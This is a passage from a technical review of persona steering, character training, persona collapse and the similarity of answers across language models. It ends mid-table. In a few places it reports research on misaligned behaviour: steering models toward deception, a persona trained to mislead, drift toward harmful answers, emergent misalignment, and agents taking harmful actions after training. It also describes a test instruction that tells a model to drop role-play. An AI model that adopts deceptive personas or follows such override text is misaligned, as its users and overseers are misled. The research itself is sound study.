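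While the model generates text, steering replaces each activation h with h + α · v, where α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the trait, so one vector can supply both a cautious member and a bold one. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and cautious responses averaged (3, 1) while reckless ones averaged (1, 1). Then v is (2, 0), and steering at α = 0.5 moves an activation of (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4). The second number, which might represent the topic, stays the same. Building a vector takes a modest amount of data. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes an altruism vector built from 50 moral dilemmas, each combined with five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes.

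Steering seems to draw on characters that the model learned very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. The vector for evil reached full strength early, but the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining, so a designer can't assume that every persona is equally available.

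The technique suits dispositions better than identities. Bas and Novak compared it with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Behaviour | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Archetypes | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering a model along a single direction can make it more agreeable, but it can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. Steering also scored far lower than prompting for professions such as doctor. In the medical system, steering might therefore produce the cautious member but not a convincing pharmacist.

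Averaged over all trials, steered answers also scored lower than prompted ones on relevance to the question (44.0 versus about 80) and coherence (49.3 versus about 88). As α increased, the trait grew stronger and then weaker, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Poorly chosen values of α may explain part of the loss. They may also affect the results in the table, because when Bas and Novak varied α, archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits.

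Designers may want to combine several traits in one persona. The textbook describes work that extracted ten vectors, one for each pole of each Big Five trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Vectors for different traits were nearly at right angles, and adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors raised both openness and extraversion, though openness rose much less. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites another study in which the Big Five directions were not independent. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the model one unit along the first also moves it half a unit along the second, so a designer who adds caution might also add some agreeableness.

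### The pull of the default assistant

Lu and colleagues mapped how a model's personas relate to its default assistant persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, computed an average activation vector for each role, and looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. The main direction was similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, evaluators and consultants were at the other, and the default assistant was near the evaluators and consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the role vectors.

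Steering slightly away from the assistant made the models take on roles more fully. The economist that had said it came from Alibaba now claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering further often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The method could strengthen a prompted persona, but it carries a safety risk. The further a response was from the assistant end, the more harmful the next answer tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

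The models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with no persona prompt, they stayed close to the assistant while helping with code or writing but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message strongly predicted where the next response would lie on the axis, and messages that asked for a bounded task or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant. If prompted personas respond in the same way, which the experiment did not test, a set of them working on a technical problem would all be pulled towards the same default.

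To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h → h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation lies along it, and τ is a threshold. If the activation lies at 2 and the threshold is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v. If the activation lies beyond 5, the formula leaves it unchanged. On prompts designed to draw out harmful personas, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering benchmark scores. However, capping keeps the model close to its assistant persona, so using it unchanged in a multi-perspective system would weaken the other personas.

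### Character training

Character training fine-tunes a model so that a persona becomes its default. Anthropic has used it since Claude 3, but companies publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained 11 personas on each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The personas included sarcastic, remorseful, mathematical, loving and deliberately misaligned ones.

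The training has three stages. First, the researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements by hand. The constitution for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The second stage, distillation, transfers the behaviour from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air. This teacher answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the student model answers the same prompts without it. The teacher's answer becomes the preferred one in each pair and the student's the rejected one. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

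−log σ(β · [log(π(c)/π_ref(c)) − log(π(r)/π_ref(r))])

where c is the chosen answer, r the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The expression comes from rearranging the formula for the best KL-penalised model, which makes β · log(π/π_ref) stand in for the reward, so DPO needs no reward model. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the value Maiya and colleagues chose, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one only lowers the loss to 0.63. Training therefore keeps pushing the two apart. The researchers also added a KL penalty and a term that rewards the chosen answers directly.

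In the third stage, introspection, the distilled model writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about its character 1,000 times each, for example by writing an encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides as the same persona. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts teaches the model details of the persona that the constitution left out. One Llama model with a nonchalant persona, for instance, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Both training stages use LoRA adapters, which the researchers merge into one adapter per persona.

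To test how robust the personas were, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise them from their responses. They then added instructions, such as one telling the model to ignore role-play and answer as its real self. Prompted personas often reverted to the generic assistant. Steered personas held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Character-trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average.

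In a second test, the trained model continued conversations that began with an answer from the untrained model. Recognition, scored by F1 (maximum 1), was higher after introspection than after distillation alone, rising from 0.79 to 0.95 on Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 on Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 on Gemma. This result matters for members that converse, since they too must continue from text written in other voices.

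A judge model also compared pairs of responses for coherence. Character training won this often:

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the students' teacher, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend checks by human raters and other judges.

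They conclude that training left general abilities largely intact except in the misaligned persona, which they had trained to mislead. Most of their figures support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 per cent to 47.9 with the persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one, while its score on a common-sense test rose by more than 10 points.

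The researchers repeatedly had each model choose between two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. Training with the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. A shared constitution makes different models more alike in manner, so a designer who wants distinct characters needs distinct constitutions. The rankings don't show whether the models' errors also became more alike.

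In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model improved only after more than about two million tokens of training, so someone running a short trial could wrongly conclude that a cautious persona can't be trained. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), gpt-oss-20b learned the preferences in its constitution and kept its capabilities, but two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original when tested as agents.

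### Measuring persona collapse

A system with recognisable personas may still lack variety across hundreds of them. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term persona collapse for populations in which differently specified personas behave alike. The researchers built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies and personality. Eight models played every persona in three tasks: a 44-question personality inventory, 131 moral dilemmas and a self-introduction. The researchers also had inventory answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

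A persona's 44 answers define a point in 44-dimensional space, and a population of personas forms a cloud of points. Xiao and colleagues describe this cloud with three measures.

*Coverage* is the share of human points that have a persona nearby. Around each human point the researchers draw a sphere that reaches to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour, and then count the spheres that contain at least one persona:

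Coverage = (1/N_h) · Σ_j 1[dist(x_j, X_g) ≤ r_k(x_j)]

N_h is the number of people, x_j is one person's point, X_g is the set of personas, dist is the distance to the nearest persona and r_k is the sphere's radius. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take five people who score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a single question. With k = 1, every radius is 1. A thousand personas that all score 3 cover the people at 2, 3 and 4, for a coverage of 0.6. Two personas, at 2 and 5, cover all five people, for a coverage of 1.

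*Uniformity* is how evenly the personas spread over the region they occupy. The Hopkins statistic measures this by comparing the distances from random locations to the nearest persona with the distances between neighbouring personas. It is near 0.5 for a random scatter, approaches 1 when the personas form tight clusters and approaches 0 when they form a regular grid.

*Complexity* is the number of independent ways nearby personas differ. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a plane. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates this number of independent ways from how fast the neighbour count grows.

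The table gives the results on the personality inventory, along with fidelity and Cohen's d. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level in a persona's description (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score. Cohen's d is the gap between the high and low personas' mean scores, in standard deviations.

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins | Local dimension | Fidelity | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
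| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

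Seven of the eight models vary in about half as many dimensions as humans, or fewer. The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her, varies in many dimensions but almost entirely outside the human range, and it barely follows its persona descriptions. In its self-introductions, 83 per cent of the variation in linguistic features came from random sampling rather than differences between personas.

Collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B answered 83.7 per cent of the personality questions with the neutral "3", yet it used the widest range of answers on the moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

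Adding personas did little to help. As Xiao and colleagues increased the number from 50 to 1,100, coverage and dimensionality grew slowly and stayed well below the human values, while clustering increased. Most new personas fell into existing clusters. The self-introductions suggest that models use some parts of a profile more than others. On average, 89 per cent mentioned the persona's gender and 86 per cent its country, but only 23 per cent mentioned its social class. These figures come from a keyword search, which can miss indirect hints.

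### Fidelity against diversity

Every model with fidelity above 0.9 had a Cohen's d above 6. The models kept "high" and "low" personas apart by pushing them to opposite ends of the scale. Xiao and colleagues note that differences between human groups usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and that psychologists call a d of 2 huge. That comparison is too harsh because groups such as men and women aren't selected for the trait. If a trait follows a normal distribution, the top and bottom thirds of people differ by a d of about 4.1. The faithful models all exceed this, and Qwen3-32B's d is more than three times as large.

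Fine-tuning for role-play had mixed results in CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on literary characters. On the personality inventory, coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 and clustering rose. The exaggeration of traits almost halved, but fidelity also fell. Answers to the moral dilemmas and self-introductions became more varied.

The Qwen3-32B family shows similarly mixed results. Supervised training on personas, which produced CoSER-Qwen-32B, reduced coverage from 0.64 to 0.56 and exaggeration from 13.7 to 9.6. HER-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, had a coverage of only 0.38, but it was less clustered than the original model, had a higher local dimension, and used almost as wide a range of answers as people do. CoSER-Qwen-32B only approximates HER-32B's intermediate stage, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the effects of supervised training and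 reinforcement learning.

These experiments tested two role-play pipelines but no general-purpose frontier model. They don't show what would happen if each persona had its own constitution and adapter.

### Richer descriptions can make personas more alike

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that describing each persona in more detail can make collapse worse. They began with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background in steps. For each persona, they averaged the model's final-layer activations over a set of questions, and then measured the distances between these averages. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the most detailed. In a 90-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell by 55 per cent.

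Length alone doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers kept the attributes fixed and stretched the description to more than 2,000 tokens, the distances did not shrink steadily. Instruction tuning increased the contraction from about 35 per cent in the base Qwen model to 59 per cent in the tuned one.

Distances between activations are an indirect measure, but behavioural tests supported the same conclusion. Age-and-gender personas correctly predicted whether social media posts and marketing emails would attract high or low engagement 61.8 per cent of the time, against 50.7 per cent for detailed customer profiles written by experts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that attributes interact. Education and gender tended to combine well with other attributes, while political identity and income often made the simulation less faithful.

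This may explain some of the persona collapse that Xiao and colleagues found, because they gave all their personas detailed profiles with 26 attributes. Short descriptions might have produced a more varied population.

### Personas on tasks with correct answers

Survey tests measure whether personas answer as a human population would. A medical system with three personas has no population to imitate, and exaggerated differences may help if its designers want one persona to be far more cautious than another. Two personas could check different steps of a proof even if they give identical answers about how sociable they are, and they could make the same arithmetic mistake despite disagreeing on all 44 survey questions, because they run on the same weights.

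Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, tested prompted personas on a task with reference answers. Two agents labelled excerpts from online mathematics tutoring and discussed their disagreements, and a third agent settled any that remained. The agents had assertive, empathetic or neutral personas. The study covered more than 77,000 decisions by six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Mixing personas delayed agreement in four of the models but did not robustly improve accuracy. A single agent did as well or better in most conditions.

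The personas therefore changed how the agents discussed the excerpts but did not make their labels more accurate. However, the personas differed only in manner. Giving each persona a different method, such as working forwards from the evidence or looking for counterexamples, would better test whether prompting can produce agents that catch one another's mistakes.

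## Why separately trained models give similar answers

Personas that run on one model share its weights, so a designer whose personas become hard to tell apart might switch to models from different developers. But these models often respond to open-ended questions in nearly the same way, even without access to one another's answers.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind*, published in October 2025, drew its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out about 26,000 queries with many good answers, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor, and people checked the 100 used in the main experiment. The researchers then sampled 25 models at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. Top-p 0.9 limits each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent.

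The average cosine similarity between a single model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models' answers, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies. Asked to describe a slim iPhone case, both models used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

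The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt (50 from each model) and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model. A plot of the models' metaphors about time seemed to show only two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### One dominant metaphor

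In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 read the 750 answers and recorded what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. Many other comparisons appeared less often. The shares total more than 100 per cent because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Of the answers that the original researchers shared from 43 other models, 90.2 per cent compared time to a river and only 3.3 per cent to weaving.

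The re-analysis therefore finds one dominant metaphor and a tail of rarer ones, rather than two clusters. This does not make the models look more varied, since 85.1 per cent of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor used the river. But the rarer metaphors matter for remedies because they show that the models already produce alternatives under an ordinary prompt. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

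They then measured the similarity of same-prompt answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they separated the ideas, 20 or 32 per cent of these pairs were above the 0.8 threshold. In the original study's test of another sampling method, 61.2 per cent of all same-prompt pairs were above it. Same-prompt answers therefore pass the threshold two to three times as often as they would if every pair held different ideas. This excess is real, but it doesn't show that models are unusually uniform, because people also compare time to a river.

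The count of eight models has a similar weakness. If the models' answers were completely mixed, 50 drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between 1 and 22, but nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 independent-minded writers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the answers. They leave open whether the hivemind effect exists. Their own models were no more varied than the original ones on the original measure, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805.

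### Comparisons with people

An October 2026 study, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplies part of the missing human baseline. It uses 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a dataset in which volunteers wrote roughly three answers to each of the selected prompts. The researchers had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. In the comparison most relevant to multi-perspective systems, answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. The reverse was true in Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more similar than the human average. The other eight pairs each included at least one of two very small models whose output often made no sense outside English.

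People and models answered the same prompts, so the objection about unrelated text does not apply. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers' (2,337 characters against 585), and length can affect embeddings. For answers from a single model, the researchers checked this by cutting texts to 500 characters, trying two other embedding models and counting shared four-character strings. The gap remained in every check. They did not repeat the checks for answers from different models, so the baseline is weakest for the comparison that matters to a multi-perspective system. Also, volunteers' answers that differ in effort or style will have dissimilar embeddings even when they make the same point.

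One-word answers can be compared without embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 requests such as "Name a tree", repeating each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees named, and "hammer" made up 95 per cent of the tools. When the models were asked only to pick a word, 46 per cent of answers were "serendipity". When Parikh removed the one-word limit, oak was still the first tree named in 95 per cent of replies, so the limit did not create the pattern.

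For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students whom psychologists had asked to list examples. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students' first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. They varied more than the students' answers when the category was countries, because 66 per cent of the students named their own. In the 14 categories with full human data, when each model had one vote, the top answer was given by 75 per cent of models and 34 per cent of people. The models and students were tested with different procedures, and the students were a narrow group from around 2004.

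Models that don't give the most common answer mostly agree on the second most common. For example, when models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent of the answers were mustard. A designer who replaces a conventional model with a less conventional one may therefore only get the second most common answer instead of the most common.

The multilingual study and the census have different faults but reach the same conclusion, so models' answers to open requests are probably more alike than people's. Neither tested long arguments about contested questions, where members of a multi-perspective system would most need to differ.

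### The stage at which answers converge

A common explanation is that models are trained on human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text to unusual text of the same quality. Reward models can add their own bias. In the *Artificial Hivemind* data, their scores matched human ratings less closely when people judged the answers about equally good. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.05), an advantage of only 0.1 in reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.

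Preference training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the similarity appears before it starts. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) studied OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion, whose developers publish a version of each model after every training stage. The study sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 *Artificial Hivemind* prompts at every stage after pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the first of these stages, the answers to most prompts already had an average similarity above 0.7. Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning raised it only a little. The ranking of prompts by answer similarity also changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

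Supervised fine-tuning might create this uniformity or expose preferences already learned in pretraining. To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model with LoRA on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The fine-tuned model still tended to repeat one comparison for each topic except hope, where its answers were more varied.

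The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and sampled 100 new metaphors on each topic. In separate runs, the addition was the model's favourite comparison, its second favourite, its sixth or an implausible one involving food:

- The favourites rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers.
- The sixth favourites reached only 1 to 12 per cent.
- The food comparisons did not take hold. After training on a metaphor that called time a sandwich, the model most often called time a river, in 48 per cent of its answers.

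Repetition changed this result. In a further test on time alone, the model learned a plausible metaphor from one example but needed five to seven copies to learn the implausible one.

Fortier and colleagues also examined base models. Llama 3.1 8B completed "Here is a metaphor about time" in varied ways, including comparisons to a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it compared time to a river in 87 per cent of completions. With the same addition, the OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B base models compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of completions, respectively. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, although different organisations had trained them.

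Parikh found the same sequence with one-word answers. He measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of an answer's share among the other models' answers, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. An answer given by half of the other models scores 1 bit, and one given by an eighth of them scores 3. OLMo 3.1 32B averaged 5.88 bits as a base model, 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.15 at the end of training. Some of the first drop comes from learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also compared the probabilities that base models gave to the most common answers across models, about six per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance.

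Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because seven copies of a sandwich metaphor were enough to introduce convergence. Parikh's results also contain a possible exception. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it picked the word 14 per cent of the time.

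Later training can also make a model less conventional. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 models descend from the same base model, but their average surprisals are 1.61 and 3.23 bits. This means other models are about a third as likely to give v3.2's answers as v3-0324's. Pretraining seems to supply the shared preferences, and each developer's later training seems to determine how strongly a model follows them.

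### Training a member towards an unusual view

Suppose the designers of the medical system want a fourth member that favours waiting over any drug. A few examples of this view in a dataset of a thousand might not override the model's existing preference for recommending paracetamol, just as the single sandwich metaphor did not displace the river metaphor. Examples that mention both waiting and paracetamol might even strengthen that preference. But seven examples in a thousand is a very small share, and a designer with several hundred would probably succeed on questions like those in the training data.

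The view is less certain to carry over to other questions, because Fortier and colleagues tested the model with the same request they had used in training, which is the easiest case. A designer could start by sampling the untrained model to see how often it expresses the intended view. If it never does, the designer should train it on supervised examples first, because rewards alone can't teach the view. The test questions should then differ from the training questions.

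The experiment is limited evidence because it covers metaphors for only five words, one model with 8 billion parameters and a small training set. The researchers also kept the version of each model with the best general responses, which may not have been the version that had learned the new metaphors best. Most minority opinions have defenders whose arguments appear in pretraining text, whereas few people have ever called time a sandwich. An unusual view may therefore be easier to teach than the sandwich metaphor, and more like the model's sixth-ranked metaphor.

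### Shared text and shared teachers

If the preferences come from pretraining, models from different developers could share them because the developers collect much of the same public text. None of these studies tested this by training models on different pretraining text. The evidence doesn't fit the simple explanation that models repeat whatever is most frequent in text. The models' top answer was also the most frequent of the words they gave in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers when models were asked for a vegetable. If models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the top answer would have made up an average of 12 per cent of answers instead of 63. Fortier and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis, that frequency alone doesn't predict which ideas dominate.

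Distillation is a second candidate. If a student S trains on answers from a teacher T, supervised fine-tuning minimises

−Σ_y π_T(y|x) · log π_S(y|x)

This is lowest when π_S equals π_T, meaning the student gives every answer with the same probability as the teacher. Two students with the same teacher therefore have the same target, even if their architectures differ. If the teacher names an oak 95 per cent of the time, a perfect student will too, whereas a student trained on answers from the American undergraduates would name one 31 per cent of the time.

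Distillation can also happen unintentionally, as text from chatbots spreads across the web and into pretraining data. This would make the effects of pretraining harder to separate from those of later training. Base models may respond to "Sure! Happy to help." with conventional metaphors partly because their pretraining data includes output from earlier assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other two models before its answers converged.

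There is little direct evidence for why separately trained models give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* mentions shared data pipelines and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but the companies don't disclose enough to check. When Maiya and colleagues trained three models with the same teacher and the same loving constitution, the models' preferences became much more alike, but the experiment can't separate the teacher's effect from the constitution's. Parikh searched OLMo's fine-tuning data for "serendipity" and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples. In the tool-use training data, a synthetic random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. This data could plausibly explain OLMo's use of that one word, but there is no proof that it does.

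Some similarity is specific to models from the same developer. Models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to avoid common ones would predict. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar other model was from the same family, compared with an expected 43. Choosing a system's models from different families should therefore make their answers somewhat less similar.

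### Convergence inside the models

Similar answers could come from different internal processes, so researchers have also compared activations. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues, who trained models on different narrow datasets and computed the direction in the residual stream that separated misaligned from aligned behaviour. The directions from any two of these models had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

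Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, as unrelated prompts were for text. Fine-tuned versions of one model start from the same representation of harmful content, so some agreement is inevitable. The shared direction also doesn't account for all the behaviour, since removing it from an adapter's update only reduced misaligned answers from 17 to 13 per cent. Two models could also write the same direction into the residual stream using different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines this possibility by comparing attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, across three adapters for Qwen2.5-3B.

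The finding suggests that members built on one base model can have similar dispositions even when their training data differs. An adapter trained on cautious medical advice and another trained on cautious financial advice might both strengthen the same general tendency towards caution. The evidence doesn't cover models from different developers, whose activations can't be compared this directly.

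Researchers can compare the preferences expressed by models from different developers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) assigns each outcome a utility, a number chosen so that a model tends to prefer outcomes with higher utilities. The paper argues that language models have coherent value systems and that these become more alike as models grow. If so, a multi-perspective system built from the largest models would have the least variety of values.

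Later results, which concern one-word answers rather than values, give some reason for caution. Parikh found that answers became more conventional over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, but several of the fifth-generation Claude models reversed the trend. When he compared only models of the same size class, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. He also found that choices can depend heavily on wording. Models said "diamond" 30 per cent of the time when asked for a gemstone and 88 per cent of the time when asked for a precious stone. Preferences elicited with one fixed wording might agree less across models if the researchers varied it.

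### Sampling methods

Changing how a model samples is the easiest remedy to try, but it has done little. Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at 0.1, the cutoff is 5 per cent when the top token has a probability of 50 per cent, and 1 per cent when the model is less sure and the top token has only 10 per cent. *Artificial Hivemind* found that min-p at temperature 2.0 made extreme repetition less common, but 81 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt still had a similarity above 0.7. The paper treats this as a reason to change training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

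Sampling settings can remove differences that a designer wants to keep. Persona-tuned and lightly trained models were among the least conventional in Parikh's census, but much of their variety came from random sampling. At temperature 0, WizardLM-2's surprisal fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, which made it the most conventional model of all. A designer who chooses models for their unusual answers should test them at the temperature the system will use. Reasoning also makes answers more conventional. In 25 models that let users switch it off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

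### Prompts

Prompts have larger effects. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary:

| Answers compared | Plain request | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
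| Answers from one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Average answers of the 15 models | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| All answers together | 43.7 | 120.2 |

The smallest gain is in the middle row, which describes how the models differ from one another. The average dissimilarity between the models' typical answers, another measure of this, did not increase. The number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good. Prompts like these add variety within each model, but there is much weaker evidence that they will make models from different developers diverge.

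Models can give similar answers even when asked for unusual ones. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked simply for a fruit. But 44 per cent of the answers were "durian", and the three most common answers made up 84 per cent.

Another approach is to request several answers at once. In verbalised sampling, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program picks one according to those probabilities. This produces answers that the model would seldom give first. The probabilities may be unnecessary, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original verbalised prompt with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4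 per cent of the possibilities on Llama 8B and 92.8 per cent on GPT-4o, compared with 89.3 and 77.6 per cent for the verbalised prompt.

### Diversity-aware fine-tuning

Uniformity becomes visible during supervised fine-tuning, so changing that stage is an obvious remedy. *PRISM* (2026) notes that adding more varied examples isn't enough if training still collapses them into one dominant pattern. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) therefore changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The standard loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. The paper's loss, TOFU, modifies this in two ways.

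One change in TOFU limits how confident the model becomes by computing the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, in which each one is raised to the power 1/β and then rescaled. This β is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the model gives the correct one a probability of 80 per cent. At β = 0.5, the sharpened probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. The pull on the correct token's score is 1 minus this probability, so it is 0.06 instead of 0.20. The updates therefore shrink earlier in training, which leaves more probability on the other token.

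The other change multiplies the update by a weight that favours tokens the model doesn't yet predict well:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p

With γ = 2, a token with a probability of 90 per cent gets a weight of 0.03, and one with a probability of 30 per cent gets 1.00. Rare patterns in the training data therefore count for more. Using the first change alone gives an earlier method called GEM, and applying the weight to the standard loss gives focal loss.

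Klypa and Cherednichenko tested the methods on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset. The table gives results on short open-ended requests for three models that had only been pretrained. The first number in each cell is Self-BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower values mean more variety. The second number is a judge model's quality score out of 5.

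| Fine-tuning | Mistral-12B | OLMo-2-13B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
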